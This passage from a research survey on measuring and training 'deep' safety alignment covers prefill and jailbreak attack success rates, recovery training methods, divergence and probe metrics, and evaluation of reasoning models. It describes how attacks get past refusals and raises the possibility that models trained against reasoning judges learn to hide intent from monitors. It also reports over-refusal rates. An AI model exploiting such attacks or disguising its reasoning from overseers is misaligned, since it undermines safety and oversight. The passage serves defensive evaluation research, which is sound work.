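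This training raised Llama-2-Chat's overall score on C2-Eval from 61.6 to 83.5. Qwen2 7B rose only from 85.5 to 86.9, since it had less room to improve. The effect on jailbreaks depended on the attack. For Llama-2-Chat, the success rate of GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, fell from 71.0% to 38.6%. But the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves persuasive prompts, fell only from 54% to 52%. A model can therefore become much better at recovering from a prefill while remaining about as vulnerable to some attacks that don't use one.

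Yuan and colleagues gave models more places to practise turning back. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, has two parts. One places a random length of harmful text before a refusal. The other trains the model to give "sorry" a high probability as the next token at every position in a harmful answer. For a request x, a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the quantity to minimise is

−log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁).

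A 200-token harmful answer gives the model one turn to learn from in the first term and 200 in the second.

Researchers tested six kinds of attack and labelled the answers by hand. For Llama-3-70B, the average attack success rate fell from 70.6% after standard safety training to 8.8% with the new method. The contribution of each part of the method is clearest in two of the attacks. One removes the chat template's markers so that the model treats the request as text to complete, and the other hides the request in a programming task.

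| Safety training for Llama-3-70B | Template markers removed | Request hidden in code |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Harmful starts only | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| Both | 4.0% | 21.5% |

Training on harmful starts worked well when the markers were missing but did not help with requests hidden in code, where the harm becomes clear only as the model fills in the program.

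Yuan and colleagues also recorded where refusals appeared in answers the models wrote from the beginning. In the official Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 478 of 480 refusals started within the first five tokens. Among models trained to say "sorry" at every position, 22.3% of responses had a refusal after the thirtieth token. This is useful evidence because the answers were not forced to begin with harmful text, although the attacks did influence them.

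A model that refuses late may already have given some harmful steps. When the researchers rescored the answers to count even a partial set of harmful steps as a success, the average success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so most late refusals came before the model had given any harmful steps. This check is simple to add to any recovery test.

The training also increased over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered over-refusal to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. The remaining XSTest examples were the test set, so over-refusal may fall less on other harmless requests.

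Xie and colleagues combined harmful starts with interference inside the model. Their method, DeepRefusal, uses a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that is strongly linked to refusing. During training they removed this pattern at random layers and tokens, so that the model had to learn to refuse without it. A smaller part of the training used harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. These are the success rates of a prefill attack on 500 requests:

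| Model | Original | Plain refusal training | With harmful starts | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Training on harmful starts accounts for nearly all of DeepRefusal's improvement against the prefill attack. Without them, the attack still succeeded 83.7% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Removing the refusal direction during training mattered more for other attacks. On requests hidden in code, it cut the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B from 46.7% to 0.2%, but it also raised over-refusal from 20.0% to 28.5%. Plain refusal training more than doubled the prefill attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B, so more safety training does not always make alignment deeper.

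The table has one rate per model, so it cannot show how soon the models recovered or how they would respond to openings much longer than the 25 tokens used in training.

Recovery can also mean restoring a model's safety after fine-tuning has damaged it, as in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025). Prefill attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time after that paper's method was applied, which the paper presents as a clear improvement on earlier methods. Other researchers apply recovery training to reasoning text. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on their own unsafe reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), longer flawed openings helped up to about 500 words but not at 700.

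### Models that delete what they wrote

Some models recover by discarding harmful text instead of adding a refusal after it. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to produce a reset token when its answer becomes unsafe and start again. The software removes everything up to the reset token before returning the answer. The model can still read the discarded text while it writes the new version, which may help it avoid the same mistake. It can reset only once, but the paper reports that the text after a reset is almost always safe.

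*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a more selective version. The model names the type of violation and then produces a token that indicates how far to go back, so it can keep the harmless part of its answer.

For these models, a tester needs to score both the raw output and the answer that the user receives. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful tokens, resets and then refuses. The final answer is harmless, but the discarded text can still be read by anyone who runs the model on their own machine or uses a service that displays each token as the model produces it. Scoring only the final answer would overstate safety unless the service holds back the text until it is complete.

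The same problem arises when software outside the model interrupts a harmful answer. The defence from Zhang and colleagues, which reinserts the marker that opens the model's turn, checks the answer only about every 100 tokens. Even if every check works, an answer that becomes harmful just after one check can run for nearly 100 tokens before the next. Evaluators should therefore report both the recovery rate and the number of harmful tokens that reached the user before the harmful answer stopped.

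## Measuring depth from token probabilities and internal states

Sampling and judging thousands of continuations is slow, and the judge's errors carry over into the depth curve. A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can avoid both problems. Testers usually give the base model and the aligned model the same harmful answer and compare their predictions at every position. If the predictions are nearly the same at some position, safety training has changed little there.

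### Comparing two models on the same answer

A single run of a language model over a complete answer gives the next-token probabilities at every position, so 330 harmful answers and two models take 660 runs. A full sweep by sampling can take more than 12,000 continuations, each of which needs a run for every token.

The standard way to compare the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. At position t of a harmful answer h to request x, it is

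D(t) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v | x, h₍<t₎) × ln [P_aligned(v | x, h₍<t₎) / P_base(v | x, h₍<t₎)],

where h₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t and the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The result is in nats. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and large if the aligned model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that continues the harmful answer.

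| Position | Refusal probability, base model | Refusal probability, aligned model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.99 | 2.22 nats |
| Later | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.002 nats |

The calculation for the first position is

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.90) = 2.27 − 0.05 = 2.22.

At the later position, the aligned model is 1.5 times as likely to refuse as the base model, but it still continues the harmful answer 97% of the time, so the divergence between the two models is tiny.

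The divergence depends on the order of the models. With the base model first, it would be 3.82 nats at the first position. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the divergences from both orders, which would give 3.02 nats here. Divergences from studies that use different versions of the formula are therefore not comparable.

### Where the divergence falls

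Qi and colleagues ran this comparison on their Harmful HEx-PHI answers with one pair of Llama models and one pair of Gemma models. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. After recovery training, Llama-2-7B-Chat differed far more from its base model at the later tokens. It also resisted prefills far better, which is consistent with the change in its token probabilities.

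In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues report that the divergence for Llama-3.1-8B started at about 1.8 nats and fell to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Half a nat is still sizeable, since in the two-token example it would be enough to raise the probability of a refusal from 2% to about 27%. But a change in punctuation alone could also produce a divergence of half a nat, so its size alone does not show whether the model has become any safer at that position.

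Much of the difference between base and aligned models seems to be stylistic. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and the most frequent were line breaks, brackets and other formatting. *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a model to imitate a safer version of itself, classified the tokens on which the two versions differed strongly. Only 29.0% of these tokens were related to safety, and they accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence.

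Bach and colleagues also plotted the divergence for harmless requests and found that it declined there too. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern outside safety. Fine-tuning of any kind may change the start of an answer most, so a declining curve on harmful text is weak evidence about safety training in particular.

A natural control is to run the same comparison on harmless answers. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) does this for a method that trains models to reason about safety. Divergence stayed high throughout the answers on a safety dataset and very low on a general one. This is better evidence than the safety result alone, because a general change in style would probably have raised divergence on both datasets. It still does not show that the extra divergence consists of refusals.

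A tester can also separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of the token itself. *Reducing the Safety Tax* averages the divergence at each position over 500 answers, then checks whether a token's divergence is above or below the average for the positions where it appears. If a token has an average divergence of 1.5 nats and other tokens at the same positions average 1.2, position accounts for 1.2 nats and the token itself for 0.3.

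### Choosing the reference model

The result depends on which model the tester uses for comparison. *ShallowDefend* compares its model, which assesses each request before answering, with the base model. The divergence is high from the first token and stays high throughout. A second model with the same answer format but no safety alignment shows the same pattern, so the comparison with the base model mostly measures the difference in format and is poor evidence of deep alignment. When the two trained models are compared with each other, the divergence builds up during the assessment, peaks near the decision and then gradually disappears.

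Even a small mismatch between the base and aligned models can affect the measured divergence. When Bach and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests, they used Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned one. These belong to different releases, so some of the divergence may have nothing to do with alignment.

A diffusion language model starts with blank positions and fills them in over several steps, often out of order. *A2D* (2025) therefore measures the divergence at each decoding step instead of each position. On 150 harmful requests, the divergence also fell as decoding went on, whatever order the model used.

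### Suppression of harmful tokens

KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot show whether training made harmful text more likely or less. A simpler measurement looks only at the token that actually comes next in the harmful answer:

δ(t) = ln P_unaligned(h_t | x, h₍<t₎) − ln P_aligned(h_t | x, h₍<t₎).

A positive value means the aligned model gives the harmful token a lower probability. In the two-token example, this per-token suppression is ln(0.90 / 0.01) = 4.50 at the first position and ln(0.98 / 0.97) = 0.01 at the later one.

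Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used this measurement to compare two ways of training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The standard method, direct preference optimization, goes through the pairs in random order and raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one. The new method starts with easier pairs and moves on to harder ones in stages. On 200 unsafe answers kept out of training, mean suppression over positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the new one, averaged over three models. Prefill attacks also succeeded less often:

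| Model | No safety training | Standard method | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the better resistance to prefills to stronger suppression later in the answer. That is plausible, but the new method also made the models safer without a prefill. Averaged over the three models, harmful responses to plain requests fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, which is proportionally slightly more than the fall in prefill success from 45.3% to 22.6%. Some of the improvement may therefore be a general gain in safety that has little to do with depth.

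Suppression has a close connection to the definition of deep alignment. Adding up δ(t) over all positions after k gives

ln [P_unaligned(h₍>k₎ | x, h₍≤k₎) / P_aligned(h₍>k₎ | x, h₍≤k₎)].

This shows how much less likely the rest of the answer has become after its first k tokens, and Qi and colleagues want to keep that probability low. But it applies only to one exact wording of the answer. A mean of 3.3 over the 81 positions from 20 to 100 adds up to about 267 nats, so the standard method made that stretch of text less likely by a factor of around 10¹¹⁶. Prefill attacks still succeeded against those models 45.3% of the time on average, because a model can word the same harmful information in many other ways.

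The unsafe test answers also came from the same collection as the training data, and the training directly lowers the probability of similar answers. Measuring the drop in probability for harmful answers by a different author, and for harmless answers of similar length, would show how much of the drop is specific to harm.

### Harm information

Young offers a theoretical reason why divergence should fade along an answer. He assumes that every complete answer has a harm score between 0 and 1. Let H(t) be the expected score after the first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might finish. Each token can raise or lower this expectation, and Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change:

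I(t) = E[(H(t) − H(t−1))²].

As an illustration, suppose a model starts with a refusal 90% of the time and is always harmless after that. The other 10% of the time it starts by agreeing, and its second token then decides whether the answer will be harmful, with a probability of 80%. The expected harm is 0.08 before the model writes anything. The first token moves it to 0 or 0.80, and after an agreement the second token moves it to 0 or 1:

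I(1) = 0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.72² = 0.058

I(2) = 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.016

The first token carries 78% of the information about harm, and the second carries the rest. Later tokens add none because the first two already determine whether the response is harmful.

Training that minimises expected harm works by favouring tokens that lead to less harm than the alternatives. Young proves that the training signal at each position is the covariance between the expected harm after each possible token and the effect of the model's parameters on that token's log-probability. Once every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, so there is no training signal. Young calls the point where this happens the harm horizon. Before the horizon, the signal is at most a constant times the square root of the harm information, I(t), so dividing the harm information by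 100 divides this upper limit by 10.

From this he predicts that the divergence at each position will be at most proportional to λ² × I(t), where λ is the weight that training gives to avoiding harm rather than staying close to the base model. This is an upper limit. Positions with almost no harm information should have almost no divergence, but a position with a lot of harm information need not have a large one. The prediction also depends on several assumptions:

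- λ is small, so that the aligned model stays close to the base model. Real safety training can change the opening enormously, as in the example where refusal rises from 0.10 to 0.99.
- The probabilities at different positions can change independently. In a real model, the same weights produce every token.
- The harm score is fixed and known, and depends only on the text. In practice, developers train on the scores of an imperfect reward model.

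Lyu and colleagues derive a similar pattern from how predictable the later tokens are, so the observed fading does not by itself confirm Young's theory. Answers in which the harm is decided late could help distinguish the two explanations. Young's theory allows a strong training signal at the deciding token wherever it comes, but Lyu and colleagues' explanation implies a weak one if that token is already highly predictable under the base model.

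Young also considers the case without the second assumption. Training that changes the shared weights to produce better openings also changes the probabilities of later tokens. He shows that beyond the harm horizon these changes are uncorrelated with expected harm. An aligned model could therefore differ noticeably from its base model late in an answer and still be no more likely to switch to a refusal.

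For this reason, Young recommends measuring the probability of a recovery token, the quantity in his definition of a recoverable model, alongside the divergence. Together they can distinguish four cases:

| Late divergence | Late recovery probability | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | As low as in the base model | Shallow alignment |
| High | As low as in the base model | Training changed something other than recovery |
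| High | Well above the base model | Possible deep alignment |
| Near zero | High in both models | The base model already recovers |

In the last case, the model may be quite safe after a harmful start even though safety training contributed nothing there. A tester who looked only at the divergence would wrongly call it unsafe.

Harm information is harder to measure than either of these, so it is more useful for explaining a depth curve than for producing one. To estimate H(t), a tester has to sample and judge many continuations after each possible token, which brings back the computation and the judging errors that using probabilities was supposed to avoid.

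### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state may contain information that has little effect on what it writes. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers without changing the model.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful answers. They took 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, and cut the answers to 500 tokens. Every 25 tokens, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and recorded the hidden state there. A linear probe on these states classified over 99.5% of validation examples correctly in every model family tested. Probes on the last token of the answer were consistently less accurate.

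The 60,000 validation examples came from only 3,000 conversations, so they are far from independent. But the probes also worked on other datasets. On Gemma-2-9B with a 500-token harmful prefill, they flagged 99.7% to 100% of answers on four benchmarks and only 0.4% of answers to the harmless XSTest requests. The detection rate stayed near 100% with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

This signal often did not show in the models' output. The ordinary Gemma-2-9B almost never refused after such a prefill. A DeepSeek model often failed to refuse even when Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker and let the model continue, but the probe still detected nearly all of its harmful answers. The signal also persisted after fine-tuning on harmful answers, with the probe still flagging about 90% of harmful openings on Gemma-2-9B.

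### Whether recognising harm counts as depth

Recognizing harmful content does not count as depth under Qi and colleagues' definition, because deep alignment concerns what the model goes on to write. Counting recognition as depth would give a nearly perfect score to a model that completes almost every harmful answer.

Evidence also suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction in the hidden states for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless request as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model. The change in hidden states that accompanied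 a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer (1 would mean the same direction). This helps explain how a model can detect harm about equally well in several languages but refuse much more often in some than in others.

Researchers can also probe for refusal itself, as *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) did in models that reason before answering. In poorly aligned models, the refusal signal dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the final answer. This kind of probe comes closer to measuring depth because it tracks the model's tendency to refuse, not only what the model has detected.

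Recognition is still useful in practice because software can act on it. If a service runs the probe regularly and stops the answer whenever it detects harm, the system can have far greater depth than the model alone. Testers should report the system's depth and the model's depth separately. The "refusal rate" that Zhang and colleagues give for the probe is the rate at which software would stop the answer, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can remove that software.

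High accuracy also does not prove that a probe has found a concept of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on requests instead of answers. Accuracy was above 98% on data like the training set but often fell sharply on other data. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data like the training set. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, the probes still labelled most of the requests malicious.

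The probes of Zhang and colleagues read a different part of the conversation, and their results on new benchmarks and XSTest suggest that they are much less fragile. Three further checks would make the case stronger:

- Train a word-counting classifier on the same answers, to see how much of the accuracy comes from vocabulary.
- Test the probe on harmful answers rewritten to be harmless with the same structure.
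- Train the same probe on the base model. If it does equally well, the ability to recognise harm probably came from pretraining and says little about safety training.

### The gap at the first token

Some measurements cover only the start of an answer. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) uses the refusal-affirmation logit gap at the first position after a harmful request. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The gap is the highest logit among a list of refusal tokens, such as "Sorry", minus the highest among a list of affirmative tokens, such as "Certainly". A gap of g means the leading refusal token is e^g times as likely as the leading affirmative one.

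The paper compared base and aligned versions of three small models on 520 AdvBench requests. Safety training widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of requests, depending on the model.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 |

A gap of 1.5 makes the leading refusal token about 4.5 times as likely as the affirmative one, while a gap of 12.7 makes it over 300,000 times as likely. Both models could score high on an ordinary refusal test, so the gap adds information about how firmly a model refuses. Li and Liu also show that adding text to a request can close the gap and lead to harmful answers.

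But the gap doesn't measure depth, because it covers only the first token, which a prefill skips. Li and Liu state that they measure the margin at that token and not the safety of the model as a whole. A tester could extend the measure to later positions by prefilling the first k tokens of a harmful answer and subtracting the logit of the answer's next token from the highest refusal logit. The list of affirmative tokens would not suit these positions, because words like "Certainly" rarely occur mid-sentence.

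The gap can also mislead at the first position. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to begin with words like "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse, so their gap would look dangerously small even on requests they refuse.

### When a large divergence is unsafe

If training in the two-token example had lowered the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.10 instead of raising it, the divergence would have been 3.82 nats, more than the 2.22 nats for the model that became safer.

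Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured its divergence from the original aligned model. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The divergence also grew, so in this experiment a larger divergence meant a less safe model.

A method can also raise the divergence by design. Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured while the aligned model was writing. As expected, the divergence rose, from between 0.5 and 1.8 nats to between 6 and 10. The success rate of a four-token prefill attack also fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, which is better evidence that the method works.

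### Access to the models

Each measurement needs a different kind of access:

| Measurement | Access to the tested model | Second model needed |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Probabilities of all tokens | Base model |
| Per-token suppression | Probability of each harmful token | Base or unaligned model |
| Recovery probability | Probabilities of the recovery tokens | None, except to show what training changed |
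| Harmfulness probe | Hidden states | None |
| Logit gap | Scores of the listed tokens | None, except to show what training changed |

Outside testers can rarely compute the divergence for a commercial model, because they would also need the base model and its full probabilities. Even for an open-weight model, the developer may have published only the aligned version. Kumar and colleagues started from models whose safeguards had been removed and used these as the unaligned reference. This substitute is practical, but such a model differs from the original base model, and its probabilities may still partly reflect the earlier alignment.

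The two models also need the same tokenizer, or their positions and vocabularies will not match. Chat templates are harder to equalise. Li and Liu applied the aligned model's template to both models, which keeps the inputs identical but gives the base model markers it may never have learned to use. Omitting the template for the base model avoids this, but then part of the divergence comes from the difference in input. Running the comparison both ways on a small sample would show how much the template matters.

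Even with full access to the model, a tester should sample some continuations at a few prefill lengths and judge them, because the size of a probability shift does not show how often the model will recover.

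## Testing models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it gives a final answer, with a marker between the two stages. If z is the reasoning and y is the answer to request x, the probability of the whole output is

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

A tester can put the harmful start in the reasoning or in the answer. A start in the reasoning can lead to harm in either stage, while a start in the answer can affect only the answer, because the reasoning comes first. A single depth curve cannot distinguish these cases. A model may also write detailed harmful steps in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. A judge that reads only the answer would score this as a recovery, but one that also reads the reasoning would score it as a failure. Short scoring windows are another problem, since C2-Eval examines only 32 tokens and a reasoning model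 would usually need more than that to reach its answer.

### Results by stage

In their main tests of most reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues put the harmful start in the reasoning. When an attack succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, the reasoning typically contained almost all of the harmful content, and the model often refused afterwards. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks.

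When the start was in its reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced harmful output for 25% of requests. It usually noted briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. In a configuration that affected the final answer, it produced harmful output for at least 99% of requests. A tester who measured only the reasoning stage would have thought the model fairly robust.

The table shows the share of the 179 ClearHarm requests on which at least one of 115 attempts succeeded.

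| Model | Reasoning stage, no harmful start | Reasoning stage, harmful start | Answer stage, no harmful start | Answer stage, harmful start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 83.2% | 99.4% | 14.0% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 97.8% | 8.9% | 96.6% |

In the answer-stage tests, the models did not reason first, which changed their baselines. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-120b was harmful far more often, so reasoning seems important to its safety. The other two models were harmful far less often, perhaps because most of their harmful text had been in the reasoning. Each stage therefore needs its own baseline. For gpt-oss-120b, comparing the 100% harmful rate after a harmful start with the 0.6% baseline from the reasoning stage would attribute a rise of 99 percentage points to the harmful start, although 29 of those points come from the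 configuration alone.

Some newer Qwen models reasoned anyway in the answer-stage test, so Struppek and colleagues do not report separate results for them. Testers should read some outputs to confirm which stage a test has reached.

### Judges disagree about reasoning

The 25% figure for gpt-oss-120b also depends on requiring both judges to agree. The next table shows each judge's results separately for the same 115 attempts.

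| Model and place of the harmful start | GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both on the same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 40.2% | 84.4% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, reasoning | 95.5% | 100% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct, answer | 97.2% | 100% | 97.2% |

The judges mostly agreed when they read only an answer, but often disagreed when they also read the reasoning. The gap is wider still for the most effective kind of prefill. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the success rate was 87.7% according to one judge and 97.2% according to the other, but the combined rate was only 32.4%. For the Instruct version, which does not reason first, the combined rate was 87.2%. Much of the Thinking version's apparent robustness may therefore come from disagreement between the judges.

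One possible cause is how the judges treat late refusals. Under GPT-OSS-Safeguard's written policy, a refusal after harmful instructions does not cancel the harm, while Qwen3Guard uses its own categories. Another possible cause is false alarms. Even with no harmful start, Qwen3Guard flagged at least one response from gpt-oss-120b on 46.9% of requests, compared with 7.8% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

### Whether harm in the reasoning should count

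Struppek and colleagues count harmful reasoning even when a refusal follows, because the harmful reasoning they inspected was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so a later refusal does not keep that content from them. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also gave their judge both the reasoning and the answer, to check that the reasoning did not disclose harmful content before a safe answer. Their method trains a model to assess risk at the start of its reasoning, partly because a model that does so later may already have written something harmful.

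Researchers who judge only the answer measure what users receive from a service that hides the reasoning. A model may also have to reason about a request to recognise that it is harmful. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* gives an example in which the request disguises the name of a gun part with unusual characters. The model works out the name, reasons that helping could be illegal and moves towards a refusal. A judge that flags any reasoning about weapons would count this as a failure. If developers optimise against such a score during training, models may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning, which would then be less useful for monitoring them.

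Judging a model's reasoning as well as its answers may have a large effect on the results. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the ordinary Qwen3-8B failed 44.0% of the time when Zhang and colleagues judged only its answers, and 62.3% when Wei and colleagues judged both its reasoning and its answers. The two groups used different judges, so harmful reasoning may explain only part of the gap.

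The case for counting harmful reasoning is strong for an open-weight model. If a service hides the reasoning, the final answer gives a better estimate of harm to the public, but the reasoning is still worth measuring because a leak or policy change could expose it. In both cases, the judge should look for information that someone could use to cause harm, rather than any mention of a harmful subject.

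### RECAP

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding good final answers, which gives the models little practice at recovering from bad reasoning. The *Flawed Thinking* paper, from October 2025, tested whether models could recover by making them continue from the first 200 words of a weakly aligned model's reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered 72.2% of the StrongREJECT requests safely on its own, but only 35.1% after the flawed start.

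The paper's training method, RECAP, sometimes has the model continue from flawed reasoning during reinforcement learning. Some harmful requests come with 500 words of unsafe reasoning from another model, and some harmless requests come with reasoning that argues for a refusal. To earn a high reward, the model has to abandon the supplied reasoning and answer appropriately. Training adjusts the model only on the words it writes itself.

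The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that test for over-refusal and 3,000 mathematics problems. The researchers trained two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and compared RECAP with the same kind of reinforcement learning without flawed starts. GPT-4o judged the safety of the final answers on StrongREJECT, and a separate judge scored helpfulness on harmless XSTest requests.

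| Model | Training | Safe answers, no flawed start | Safe answers, flawed start | Helpfulness on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None added | 57.8% | 45.1% | 90.4 |
| Llama-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 78.0 |
| Llama-8B | RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 91.9 |
| Qwen-14B | None added | 68.7% | 49.2% | 96.0 |
| Qwen-14B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 80.5% | 96.8 |
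| Qwen-14B | RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% | 96.8 |

The two trained versions of Qwen-14B were nearly 18 percentage points apart after a flawed start, a difference that an ordinary safety test could not have revealed. RECAP also avoided the 12-point loss of helpfulness that ordinary reinforcement learning caused in Llama-8B. Scores rose slightly on two mathematics tests and did not change on a third.

The supplied reasoning had to be flawed for the training to help. Supplying safe reasoning instead produced a less safe model than ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because the model could earn its reward by simply continuing the reasoning it was given. Supplying flawed reasoning for every harmful request was also worse than supplying it for half of them, because the model never practiced starting safely on its own.

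The test starts came from a different model than the training starts, but they were shorter, at 200 words instead of 500. A harder test supplied all of the reasoning, so the model could recover only in its answer. The RECAP models still answered safely 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

These scores do not measure how much harm the reasoning contained. The researchers divided the reasoning that a RECAP model wrote after a flawed start into quarters and recorded where the model first questioned that reasoning. Only 31.1% of these first doubts came in the first quarter, and 12.0% came in the last. A model that first questions its reasoning in the last quarter may already have written most of a harmful answer there.

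### Self-ReSET

RECAP takes its flawed reasoning from other models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the model in training. Self-ReSET, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses the model's own mistakes:

1. A guard model checks the reasoning token by token.
2. If it flags two tokens in a row, the software cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores what came before, including that token.
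3. Later training attempts begin from the stored reasoning. The model earns a reward for a safe answer to a harmful request, or for a safe answer that is not a refusal to a harmless one.

The store holds 256 examples and drops the oldest first, so it stays current as the model's mistakes change. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, the share of safe answers rose from 48–56% to 91–95%. Refusals on XSTest fell from 8.8% to 3.6% for DeepSeek's Qwen-7B and from 3.6% to 1.6% for its Llama-8B, but rose from 1.2% to 3.6% for Qwen3-8B. The evaluation used Llama Guard 3 to classify safety and GPT-4o to identify refusals, while the training signal came from a different family of guard models.

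The researchers also measured a depth curve inside the reasoning stage. They collected unsafe reasoning that the models had written on WildJailbreak, supplied different lengths of it, and judged the final answers. The table gives the share of safe answers, including results from their own version of RECAP.

| Model | Training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | All of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
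| Qwen-7B | None added | 13.7% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen-7B | RECAP | 38.9% | 21.4% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-7B | Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 55.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-8B | None added | 17.9% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Llama-8B | RECAP | 72.4% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama-8B | Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 76.4% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 7.5% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 60.4% | 45.3% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
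| Qwen3-8B | Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 81.1% |

Self-ReSET did best at every length. Its recovery rate was stable across depths for Qwen3-8B but fell by nearly half for Qwen-7B, although Zhang and colleagues describe its recovery as stable. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 106 to 131 pieces of reasoning per model, so the margin of error would be up to 9 or 10 percentage points either way.

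RECAP scored much lower here than in its original tests. With all of the reasoning supplied, the RECAP version of Llama-8B answered safely 40.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the method because its code was not yet public, and they used different training data. But Llama-8B trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also scored far lower in their test, 22.0% compared with 70.3%, so most of the difference probably comes from a harder test, with disguised requests and reasoning closer to the model's own.

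Self-ReSET also has limits. On another set, in which the supplied reasoning plays down the seriousness of the request, the two DeepSeek models' rates of safe answers rose from zero before training to 23.5% and 37.0% after it.

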